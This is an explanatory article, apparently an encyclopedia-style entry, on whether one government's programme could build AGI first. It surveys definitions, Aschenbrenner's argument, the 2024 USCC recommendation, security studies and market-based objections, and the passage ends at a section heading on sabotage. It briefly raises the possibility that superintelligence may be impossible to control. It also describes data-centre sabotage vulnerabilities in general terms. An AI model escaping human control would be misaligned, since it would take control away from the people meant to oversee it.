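# Whether a single national programme could reach AGI first, and how its feasibility is assessed

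## What a national AGI programme would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. In a national AGI programme, one government starts, funds or directs an effort to build AGI, either in its own laboratories or through companies. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme of that kind to race to AGI. Private companies build the most capable systems today, so the debate is about what a government could add to their work or put in its place.

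### How high the bar stands

Much of the argument depends on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a fairly low bar. The framework divides general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, with its worst gaps in long-term memory.

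A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the gap in memory may close more slowly than the others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), an early academic treatment of state-led AGI efforts, puts the length of the Manhattan Project at about three and a half years. Still, a programme of that length that began in late 2026 would finish in 2030, by which time companies might already have reached 100%.

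*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets a much higher bar. It reserves the term AGI for AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the relevant people and at any level of expertise. A system that matched a good lawyer and a good chemist would still fall short if it cost more to run than they do, or if the best specialists were still better. Read literally, the definition also includes manual work, which a bigger data centre does not deliver by itself. A programme aiming for this bar would have more to achieve, but also more time to make a difference.

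Small changes of wording can move the forecast date of AGI by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites survey results in which experts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. The paper also uses five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts are tentative, but the definitions conflict whether or not those verdicts are right.

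Some people use "AGI" even more loosely. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the September 2026 launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, then welcomed his listeners to the AGI era. If that counts as reaching AGI, no government can be first, because a company has already done it. A programme would therefore need a fixed definition before it started and someone with the authority to apply it. Forethought's draft treaty for a multi-country project leaves the decision on whether the definition has been met, if necessary, to an expert committee.

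### How a frontier model is made

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI models of its time. It needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a data centre with enough electricity to run them, and a very large body of text, computer code, images and recordings. It also needs researchers to design the model and test their ideas on small versions before using the whole data centre to train a large one.

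The training run is the long computation in which the model learns from the data. The model consists of many numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across trillions of fragments over weeks or months. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the trained model.

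Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that is often used as a yardstick, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hundred thousand of them, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, the largest run known in mid-2025, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Based on its figures for the power draw of an H100 server, the hundred thousand chips would need roughly 140 megawatts.

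After the main run, the developer trains the model further by trial and reward, or reinforcement learning. The model attempts each of a set of problems many times. The problems have checkable answers, such as a program that must pass a test, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This stage requires additional computing power, a supply of good problems and reliable ways to grade the answers.

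Few organisations can do all of this. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the commentator jhallard counts three or four leading private ones and compares them to heavy industry because of their land, buildings, grid connections and gas turbines. Most such lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are competing but remain some way behind.

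A government can buy or requisition most of the physical inputs, but experience is harder to requisition, and larger training runs require more of it. Berg and Ho note, for example, that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, took longer and required far more human effort to train than expected.

### The forms a programme could take

State control is greatest where the government builds the laboratories, employs the staff and owns the result. The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent because the federal government initiated and oversaw all of it, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sketches how an AGI project under direct government control might run. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. The staff would have to make a safety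 case at set checkpoints before going further, and a separate division would track adversaries' progress.

A government could instead nationalise the companies that already have the models and the people. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose this as a fallback, arguing that commercial incentives have drawn both companies away from the public interest. Nationalisation is harder where frontier laboratories are part of much larger firms. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars and had tied their laboratories closely to the rest of the business. Buying the whole firm is implausible, and separating out the laboratory would meet heavy legal and political resistance. Staff might also leave after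 a takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about China, where a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

Under forced pooling of chips, the companies stay in private hands but the government controls the chips they train on. In the United States the likely instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that under the Act the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control how materials, services and facilities are distributed for national defence. If the government's project took up enough of the country's computing power, nobody outside it could carry out a frontier training run. This would come close to nationalisation without changing who owns the companies. She reads the Act as allowing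 this but adds that its feasibility is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

In a contract-based partnership, the government pays companies to build AGI on its terms. Forethought proposes this for a coalition of democracies, though one state could copy it. The project would hire one or more companies and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, while its members stopped frontier training for AI research outside the project. Levin and Maas had already argued that a sprint to AGI could resemble the Manhattan Project in its massive funding and strategic urgency without gathering scientists at a remote site. It could be spread over many places and work through secret support for companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an American-led partnership among allies, and predicts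 that it would be more secure than a corporate project but less secure than a purely national one. However, a project directed by several governments is not national in the sense used here.

The loosest arrangement is subsidy with security rules. Companies keep their models and continue to compete. The state helps them get power, permits and chips, and buys their services. In return, it requires security clearances, reports on new models and protection against theft. The Cairo Review argues that such a regime, similar to the one for American arms manufacturers, suits the United States better than outright state ownership. For China, it describes "state steering", mainly through procurement, technical standards and the allocation of computing power.

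Legal ownership is a poor guide to where a case falls on this range. *Soft Nationalization* and the Cairo Review both rightly distinguish ownership from control. A private company that needed official permission for every large training run could have less freedom than a state-owned one with an independent board.

### A working definition

Berg and Ho use a stricter test than the broad sense of "national programme". It has three features: the US government initiates the project, it consolidates private AI resources such as computing power, and total investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project (about 0.4%) or the Apollo Moon programme (about 0.8%) at its peak. The test works for any country if "the US government" is replaced with "a government". It doesn't specify how secret the project is or how far it relies on companies.

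Whether a proposal counts as a national AGI programme depends mostly on whether it consolidates chips and staff in one project. Subsidies with security rules fail this test because they leave both spread across rival firms. A partnership that pays several companies to run separate projects fails for the same reason, while one that combines their chips for a single training run passes. A new state laboratory that bought its own chips and left the companies alone would fail even if the government controlled it completely, as would nationalising one company out of four. Forced pooling consolidates resources by definition, so it passes if it is also funded. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 falls far short of any version of the test. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it coordinates agencies and has 120 days to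 write a report.

Spending distinguishes a national programme from private efforts less well than it seems to. Berg and Ho found that investment at Apollo's share of GDP, about $244 billion a year, was in line with a simple extrapolation of Nvidia's sales of AI hardware to American companies. Private firms could therefore meet the spending criterion without a national programme. In 2020, Levin and Maas set the threshold at ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they considered effectively beyond private means. That threshold rises as company budgets grow, so a government would have to spend much more today to stand out.

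### Three questions and four views

Arguments about feasibility often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether a programme could reach AGI depends on the state of the science. Levin and Maas describe one case in which a huge budget would do little. In this case, developers carry on at roughly their present pace until a single discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, makes AGI possible with existing technology. Nobody can schedule such a discovery, and thousands of extra engineers would have no clear task.

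Whether a national programme could reach AGI first also depends on its rivals. A slow programme might still come first if foreign competitors were far behind and it absorbed its domestic ones or denied them chips. If a rival stole its model weights and finished the work first, even a fast programme might lose.

If a national programme goes ahead, nobody will observe how quickly companies left alone would have reached AGI, so any gain in speed has to be estimated. Berg and Ho address part of that gain, estimating that consolidation alone would multiply the computing power of the largest American project by four or five and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. This would bring AGI forward by a year only if a shortage of computing power is what holds developers back. The estimate is also little help in judging a race with China, because it leaves out China's own efforts.

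There are four views on whether a single national programme could reach AGI first. The first is that a government could do it by concentrating money, chips and people in one programme. The second is that companies will get there before any government organises an attempt. The third is that rivals would match, steal or sabotage the work, stopping any one country from getting there first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) develops this possibility as its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario. The fourth is that a programme cannot aim at AGI, because nobody can specify it the way physicists could specify a bomb.

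## The case that a national programme could reach AGI first

People who think a government could reach AGI first usually start from the idea that AI improves reliably as developers add computing power. If so, the winner will be whoever gathers the most chips and electricity and keeps rivals from stealing the results. They argue that a large state can do both better than any company.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

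Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the case in June 2024. It appears in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on where AI is heading. He writes mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expects it soon after AGI, because AGI systems would take over AI research and speed it up. His argument has four steps:

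1. Scaling up today's methods leads to AGI, and shortly afterwards to superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence decides which countries hold military power.
3. Private companies cannot protect it from foreign states.
4. The United States government therefore takes charge of building it.

The claim about scaling comes from earlier essays in the series. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises the evidence that models' abilities rose steadily and predictably through many tenfold increases in computing power and data. Aschenbrenner measures the growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He extends the trend to a $100 billion cluster of chips in the late 2020s, and then to a faster phase in which millions of AI agents do the research. Feasibility depends more on this trend continuing than on any other premise. If it broke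 before AI could do research by itself, a bigger budget would buy much less.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of months could decide a war. This premise about national power would give a government a strong reason to want to be first, but it affects feasibility only indirectly, since a frightened government would spend more.

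He writes that it is "probably impossible for a private company to get good enough security" against the full force of Chinese espionage, and he considers this reason enough for a government project. He wants the government to vet and monitor the core researchers, move them into secure rooms and guard the data centres. Security also affects who could be first, because theft would wipe out a lead. But his premise shows only that companies would fail to keep a lead, not whether a government would do better.

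The last step is a prediction about politics. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration of AI, such as a system that helps novices make biological weapons, to move the American government as Covid did in early 2020. Officials played down the virus for weeks before Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He thinks the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without outright nationalisation. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Such a merger would be a national programme in the strict sense because it would consolidate chips and staff.

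Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to start well. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. An American committee then ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Delays like these could lose a race that, by his account, a few months could decide.

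Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would rush past safety problems. These are reasons to want a national programme, but they don't show that it would succeed. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project is coming whether or not it is a good idea. Even if he is right, the project could still fail, and he concedes that its competence may be the most important unknown.

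### The commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress five months later through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on trade and security relations with China. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, because a system that matched an ordinary adult at everything would meet the first but fall far short of the second.

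USCC recommends that Congress fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The companies would get money and priority access to supplies but would remain separate, each with its own chips and staff. Despite its name, the proposal is closer to a contract-based partnership than to the Manhattan Project.

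USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the annual report that led to the recommendation, mostly presents evidence about China as a rival. The commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, while each country had some advantages in data. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, as well as more than $150 billion of state-led Chinese investment in semiconductors since 2014 and a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese technology company Huawei claimed that one of its chips trained language models at up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, though outside analysts found the chip's improvement over the previous version smaller than advertised.

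Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, reported the main message of the commission (USCC) as China catching up. That may justify urgency, but a country can work hard on chips, robots and military AI without racing to AGI, and AGI does not appear in any of the chapter's key findings. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". That criticism is fair when applied to whether a programme would work, and some of the commission's own evidence suggests it might not. USCC cites researchers who found that most of China's government guidance funds, which mix state and private money, fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and incompetent management. An American programme could have the same problems.

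The commission does not appear to have repeated the recommendation. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the large technology initiative in that year's report was for quantum technology. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has chapters on China's use of data and on its attempt to control the whole AI supply chain. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), its 30 recommendations include security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a requirement that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales will not reduce American supply. The summary lists no AGI programme.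 The commission's leaders still knew of the idea, as its chair and vice chair by then were Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, whom Axios (2025) interviewed about it.

USCC's March 2026 working paper *Two Loops* still quotes the 2024 definition of AGI, but it is mainly concerned with the industrial data that Chinese factories generate by using open models. This data could give China an advantage even if export controls limit its training runs. If the advantage comes from using AI on a large scale, being first to AGI matters less.

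### What a secure programme would need

*America's Superintelligence Project*, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is about how to make a national programme work. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers, data-centre executives, and researchers and executives at leading AI laboratories. In November 2024 they toured a working data centre with former special forces and intelligence staff to see how those staff would attack it.

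One operator described an attack that would cost less than $30,000 and disable a $2 billion facility. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, but other weaknesses would take much longer to fix. Harris and Harris report that most transformer substations, which power data centres, contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, the chips that monitor a server's temperature and power. These chips are attractive targets because they have privileged access to the server and keep running when it is off. Moving this kind of production to the United States or its allies would take years.

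Harris and Harris consider all the American frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. They conclude: "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." They think putting the existing sites under government control would not be enough, and want a new data centre designed for security from the start, along with counterintelligence operations that disrupt rival projects. Since perfect security is impossible, they would aim to make any serious attack traceable, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate.

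These findings are stronger evidence that companies need a state's help than that a state would succeed. Harris and Harris acknowledge that a national programme would have the same weaknesses if it bought the same components. It would also have to trade security against speed. In April 2025 many people in Silicon Valley believed that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. On that timetable, the programme might have had to break ground on a secure data centre within months, long before it could replace its Chinese suppliers. Harris and Harris also accept that superintelligence may be impossible to control, in which case the winner would gain little from finishing first.

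The range of interviewees makes the general warning credible, but Harris and Harris quote many people anonymously and redact the methods of attack, so outsiders cannot verify details such as the cost figures. Their most convincing argument for a programme is that a government running the work itself would know how far it had progressed. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies face no such restriction, so the Chinese government could at times know more about an American laboratory's latest work than the American government does.

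### The Apollo alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree that the United States should lead in AGI but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat now at the policy research institute RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They propose a public, civilian-led effort like the Apollo programme. They estimate that each historical programme cost the equivalent of $100 billion a year in today's money, so they aren't arguing for a smaller budget.

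Chessen and Martell think any attempt to lock up AGI knowledge would probably fail and hold back American progress. Researchers all over the world have built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, since 2017. Aschenbrenner points out that the leading companies no longer publish their key algorithmic discoveries as they did a few years earlier. Both could be right, because the basic design is public but the latest improvements may not be. Secrecy helps a programme more if those improvements account for most of the lead.

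A concentrated project would also make the race a contest to build data centres and power plants, which China does well. Chessen and Martell cite Chinese plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and annual growth in power generation five times that of the United States. Export controls give the United States an advantage in chips, but China can partly offset it by using older chips in greater numbers and more efficiently. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's case, because if scale decides the race, the advantage goes to the country that builds fastest, which may not be the United States.

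One objection to a secret military AGI project is that it would make the public suspicious of AI and slow its adoption. Critics who expect this compare it to nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet lost public support because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They would consider slower adoption a defeat because, following the scholar Jeffrey Ding, they think a country's technological power depends mainly on how widely it uses a technology.

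Their programme would have seven objectives:

- spreading AI skills and tools through the economy
- building useful civilian applications, for instance in education and health care
- funding research outside the companies' current focus
- improving safety and security
- collecting national data, including data from robots and records of how experts solve problems
- expanding electricity generation, especially nuclear power
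- avoiding a militarised race with China through diplomacy

More research, data and power could bring AGI closer, and better security could protect a lead. Wider use and civilian applications would do little directly to help the United States get there first. The Apollo template is more workable partly because its goals are easier. A country could achieve most of them and still reach AGI second. Chessen and Martell also don't propose pooling the companies' chips or staff, so their programme wouldn't be national in the strict sense. It has seven goals, most with no defined end point, whereas Apollo had one that anyone could verify.

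### The advantages claimed for a state

The easiest claim to check is that a state could pool chips. Aschenbrenner wants Western countries to "use every GPU we can find", and analysts can estimate their number from sales and power use. Berg and Ho made such an estimate of the gain from consolidation. Whether the extra chips would bring AGI sooner is harder to test, because it depends on the scaling trend continuing. Aschenbrenner would also bring together the best scientists, but nobody will know how many would come until a government asks them.

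A government could also test whether it can speed up permits and power before a programme exists. It could give one data centre a DX priority rating and quick permits, then compare its construction time with that of similar private sites. Many critical components are on back-order for years, and Harris and Harris think special authorities could shorten the wait considerably. But a priority rating only changes who gets a component first, without increasing the number of electrical transformers. American law also cannot compel a factory in China to deliver one.

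Security can be partly tested. Harris and Harris suggest building a very small prototype, perhaps a group of eight chips with a simulated network, and having experts attack it. The builders would fix the faults before trying anything larger. Passing such a trial would not prove that a design is secure enough, because a foreign intelligence service may know methods that the testers don't. To show that state control was necessary, the government would also have to run the same trials on a private laboratory that had its help. Only a state can run operations against rival programmes, but the public is unlikely to see evidence of how well they work.

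Supporters also claim that a state has an advantage because it doesn't need revenue. Chessen and Martell would use this freedom to fund technical approaches that companies neglect because private investment strongly favours generative AI. This would speed the programme up only if one of those approaches turned out to be better. Aschenbrenner would use the freedom for safety, because a merged project with no domestic competitors could slow down and give up some of its lead to solve a problem before the next training run.

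This advantage is the hardest to test. If a state-funded approach succeeded, nobody could be sure that companies wouldn't have found it anyway, and if it failed, its supporters could say it needed more time. A programme would also depend on funding from a legislature that can change its mind, a risk that the commission's multiyear contracts would reduce but not remove.

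## The case that companies would get there before any government

Opponents of a national programme think companies lead because they have to earn money and compete with each other, and that a state would face neither pressure. Supporters see not having to earn money as an advantage. Opponents claim both that no government will organise a serious attempt in time and that a government that did try would be slower than the companies it replaced. Companies could win for either reason, but evidence that a programme is unlikely doesn't show that it would perform badly.

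### Whether a government would try

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, addresses only how likely a government project is. He accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about scaling and military power but doesn't think a government project follows from them. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private firms developed it and still produce most of it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. Governments buy these on the open market and keep only the last few steps secret, such as a bomber's design. Nuclear weapons are an outlier because governments oversee so much of the supply chain.

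The dispute is over whether AGI will be more like a bomb or electricity. Tabarrok expects a trained model to be a raw input that needs extra software and an organisation's own information before it can do a military job. He borrows Aschenbrenner's example of GPT-4, which solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems by itself but 14–23% with software that let it work as an agent. If the additions matter that much, an army can guard them and leave the model in private hands. Aaron Scher, replying to the post, objected that AI able to spread through the whole economy would threaten American dominance even if putting it to use took great effort. He would put the tightest restrictions on whichever stage is most expensive or easiest to deny to others. The concentrated supply of AI chips suggests that this stage is model development.

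Events in 2026 partly support both of them. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pressed OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages, and that export controls briefly forced Anthropic to disable two of its models. The government intervened in general-purpose models, as Scher would expect, and not only in their military uses. But it restricted access to them without taking over their development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also argued that a government could be heavily involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

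Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on the social network X in early 2026. The Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and OpenAI was renegotiating its own terms with the department. According to the discussion site SoylentNews, Altman wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", but that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he also called the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

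These remarks don't show that a state would be faster. Altman could have used "better" to mean safer or more legitimate. His forecast is informed, but he runs one of the companies a government would nationalise.

### Thierer's argument

Adam Thierer claims that a state would also perform worse. His paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He describes markets as a discovery process, in which many firms try different ideas and competition shows which ones work. Under government control, officials would decide which firms to support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses to allow. New ideas would have to get through reviews and licensing run by bureaucracies that are good at preserving what already exists. He points out that the public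 had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago, so officials choosing winners then could easily have missed them.

Thierer also expects companies to put their effort into pleasing politicians. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. In the late 1970s, President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to deal with the agency's problems. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he helped to dismantle it.

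Much of the rest of the argument is about liberty. Thierer fears that a government with a share in AI companies would influence what their models tell people and penalise views it disliked. He quotes a warning about "corporate-government fusion" from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). These may be good reasons to oppose a programme, but a government that censored its models could still be the first to build AGI. Thierer is also attacking a much wider set of proposals than a single national programme. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to own half of each large AI company, for example, would not by itself pool any chips.

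The comparison with airlines is weak for a race, because the board's job was to oversee an industry indefinitely, while a national programme would need to reach one goal once. Thierer credits the internet's success to firms that were free to experiment, but Fortune's AI editor, quoted on SoylentNews, notes that governments funded and largely directed the Manhattan Project, the space race and early AI research. The discovery argument is more persuasive if nobody yet knows which method leads to AGI, because officials would then have to guess.

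### Several competitors or one large project

When several laboratories try different methods, a country needs only one of them to succeed. Similarly, it needs only one of them to be well managed. Suppose each project's management is scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. A single project would score 0.5 on average, while the best of four would average 0.8. This overstates the benefit because it assumes the projects are independent. Real laboratories hire each other's staff and use similar methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

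That similarity also makes competition wasteful. Four companies that each use a quarter of the available chips for nearly the same training run learn little more than one company would, and each run is a quarter of the size it could have been. Forethought thinks pooling computing power would speed up an American programme but bureaucracy and reduced innovation would slow it down, and it finds the net effect unclear. Teams inside a single project could also compete, but only if its leaders kept funding methods they didn't favour.

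Whether consolidation would speed up AGI depends partly on how far away AGI is. Suppose pooling gives the programme a fourfold gain in computing power, the lower end of Berg and Ho's estimate, but the programme doubles its algorithmic efficiency every year while the companies it replaced would have tripled theirs. The programme starts four times ahead but loses a third of its advantage each year, so the companies would have overtaken it after nearly three and a half years. These growth rates are made up, but if the programme improves its algorithms more slowly than the companies would have, its advantage shrinks the longer AGI takes. Even in a short race, a disruptive merger could cancel the roughly one-year gain in training runs that Berg and Ho estimated, if reorganisation set the programme back a year.

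Companies also have revenue to pay for chips. If a new model sells well, the company can spend the proceeds on the next one and show investors the sales figures, without waiting for a legislature to vote. Forethought explains that revenue can support several projects at once. If AGI brings in more than twice its training cost, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. But a single project might still be more efficient, since it would pay for training only once.

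Private funding is not guaranteed either. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman rules out government bailout for OpenAI amid financing debate* (2025) reports that Altman rejected a bailout after his finance chief raised the possibility of government-backed loans. At the time, OpenAI had $1.4 trillion of data-centre and infrastructure commitments to fund. Schneier and Sanders expect OpenAI and Anthropic to collapse if investors decide that the companies cannot produce a growing return. A government might then be the only funder left, and a slow government programme would be better than none.

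Products provide feedback as well as money. Altman told Fortune (2024): "we ship imperfect products, but we have a very tight feedback loop". Users try things that a laboratory's testers never thought of, and engineers can fix the failures users find. A secret programme would lose most of this feedback, though it could recover some by giving its models to soldiers and civil servants. But serving customers uses chips that could be training the next model, and customers may want a cheaper assistant more than they want progress towards AGI.

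A state would also face delays that companies mostly avoid. An agency usually needs the legislature to approve its budget, must invite bids for large contracts, and has to deal with politicians who want the work done in their own districts. Neither Thierer nor Forethought estimates how many months this would add, and a government that considered AGI an emergency could waive many of its own rules. Companies now face political delays too, as in the GPT-5.6 and Anthropic cases, although those delays affected who could use finished models. A fair comparison would be between a state programme and companies that already need the government's cooperation.

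### OpenAI as a non-profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and tried for several years to build AGI without needing to make money. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations, along with credits and discounts on computing. Elon Musk, a co-founder and its largest backer at the time, testified that he gave roughly $38 million. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he first had $1 billion in mind.

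In 2017 OpenAI built a system that beat a top player of the video game Dota 2, and the work convinced its leaders that they needed far more computing power. In an email that July, which OpenAI has since published, Ilya Sutskever, later its chief scientist, wrote that AGI could be built "with less than $10B in hardware". Musk wrote in a 2018 email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (quoted in O'Brien 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). By 2019 OpenAI thought it would have to raise about $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash donations it had received.

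OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control, with a limit on investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) announced that the new company would focus on research, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after building safe AGI. But by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. In the process, it got valuable feedback that safety in real use was very different from what it had expected in the laboratory.

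This history shows that donors would not pay for AGI, but a government can raise taxes, and the United States could have afforded $10 billion over several years. The bigger problem would have been that the estimate was too low. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was citing the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI as a sign of what it would need. If Congress had approved $10 billion in 2019, it would have had to increase the sum repeatedly while many experts still doubted the method. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, yet its chief technology officer testified that most people at the company were very sceptical.

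OpenAI was also able to replace a funder. Altman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million after failing to get his way, which left the laboratory very short of money, according to The Mendocino Voice. It turned to other investors and then to Microsoft. A state programme would have no other funder to turn to. However, private investors have already taken the early risk, so a government starting today could copy a method that already works, at least for making useful products. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that AI investment now goes into "something we know works".

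### If the state only pooled resources

A government could collect the chips and let companies manage the research. An opinion piece in The Hill describes an arrangement like this, modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, in which the federal government owns the AI infrastructure and the private sector operates it. The piece argues against the idea and in favour of experiments driven by market demand. But many of Thierer's objections would not apply to this arrangement, because officials would not choose technical methods or design products.

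Officials would still have to decide who gets the chips. If four companies shared them equally, no training run would be larger than before. If one company got most of them, officials would be choosing which company to back. The discovery argument therefore still applies, but more narrowly, since the government would be making a few large choices instead of supervising everyday research.

Forethought suggests preserving some competition by limiting a central project to the main training run and the safety tests. The project would then share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Forethought intends this to limit the project's power, but the design would also pool chips where size matters most while keeping customers, revenue and feedback. However, rival companies would no longer try different designs for the main run, which would be a serious loss if the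 current design turns out to be wrong. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) similarly calls for publicly owned computing, data and model development alongside regulation that keeps private companies competing.

In a second analysis, published in July 2026 after OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake, the R Street Institute doubts that any state would stay out of management. It notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. It also cites Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created in the 1970s. Airbus's A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, and the French president and German chancellor then negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. The institute concedes, however, that Airbus built competitive aircraft and became a real challenger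 to Boeing, so political interference didn't stop a state-backed project from catching up with a private leader. But a two-year delay, which Airbus survived, might make a national programme lose a close race for AGI.

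## The case that rivals would deny any one country the win

Even a national programme capable of building AGI might not gain a lasting lead, because rival states could damage the programme before it finished, steal its model, or build their own a few months later. People who expect this don't need to decide whether governments or companies work faster, since rivals could cancel out the lead of either. They think being first matters only if the leader stays ahead long enough to use its advantage. Much of the argument is therefore about how fast AI would improve after AGI and how quickly rivals could respond.

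### Deterrence by sabotage

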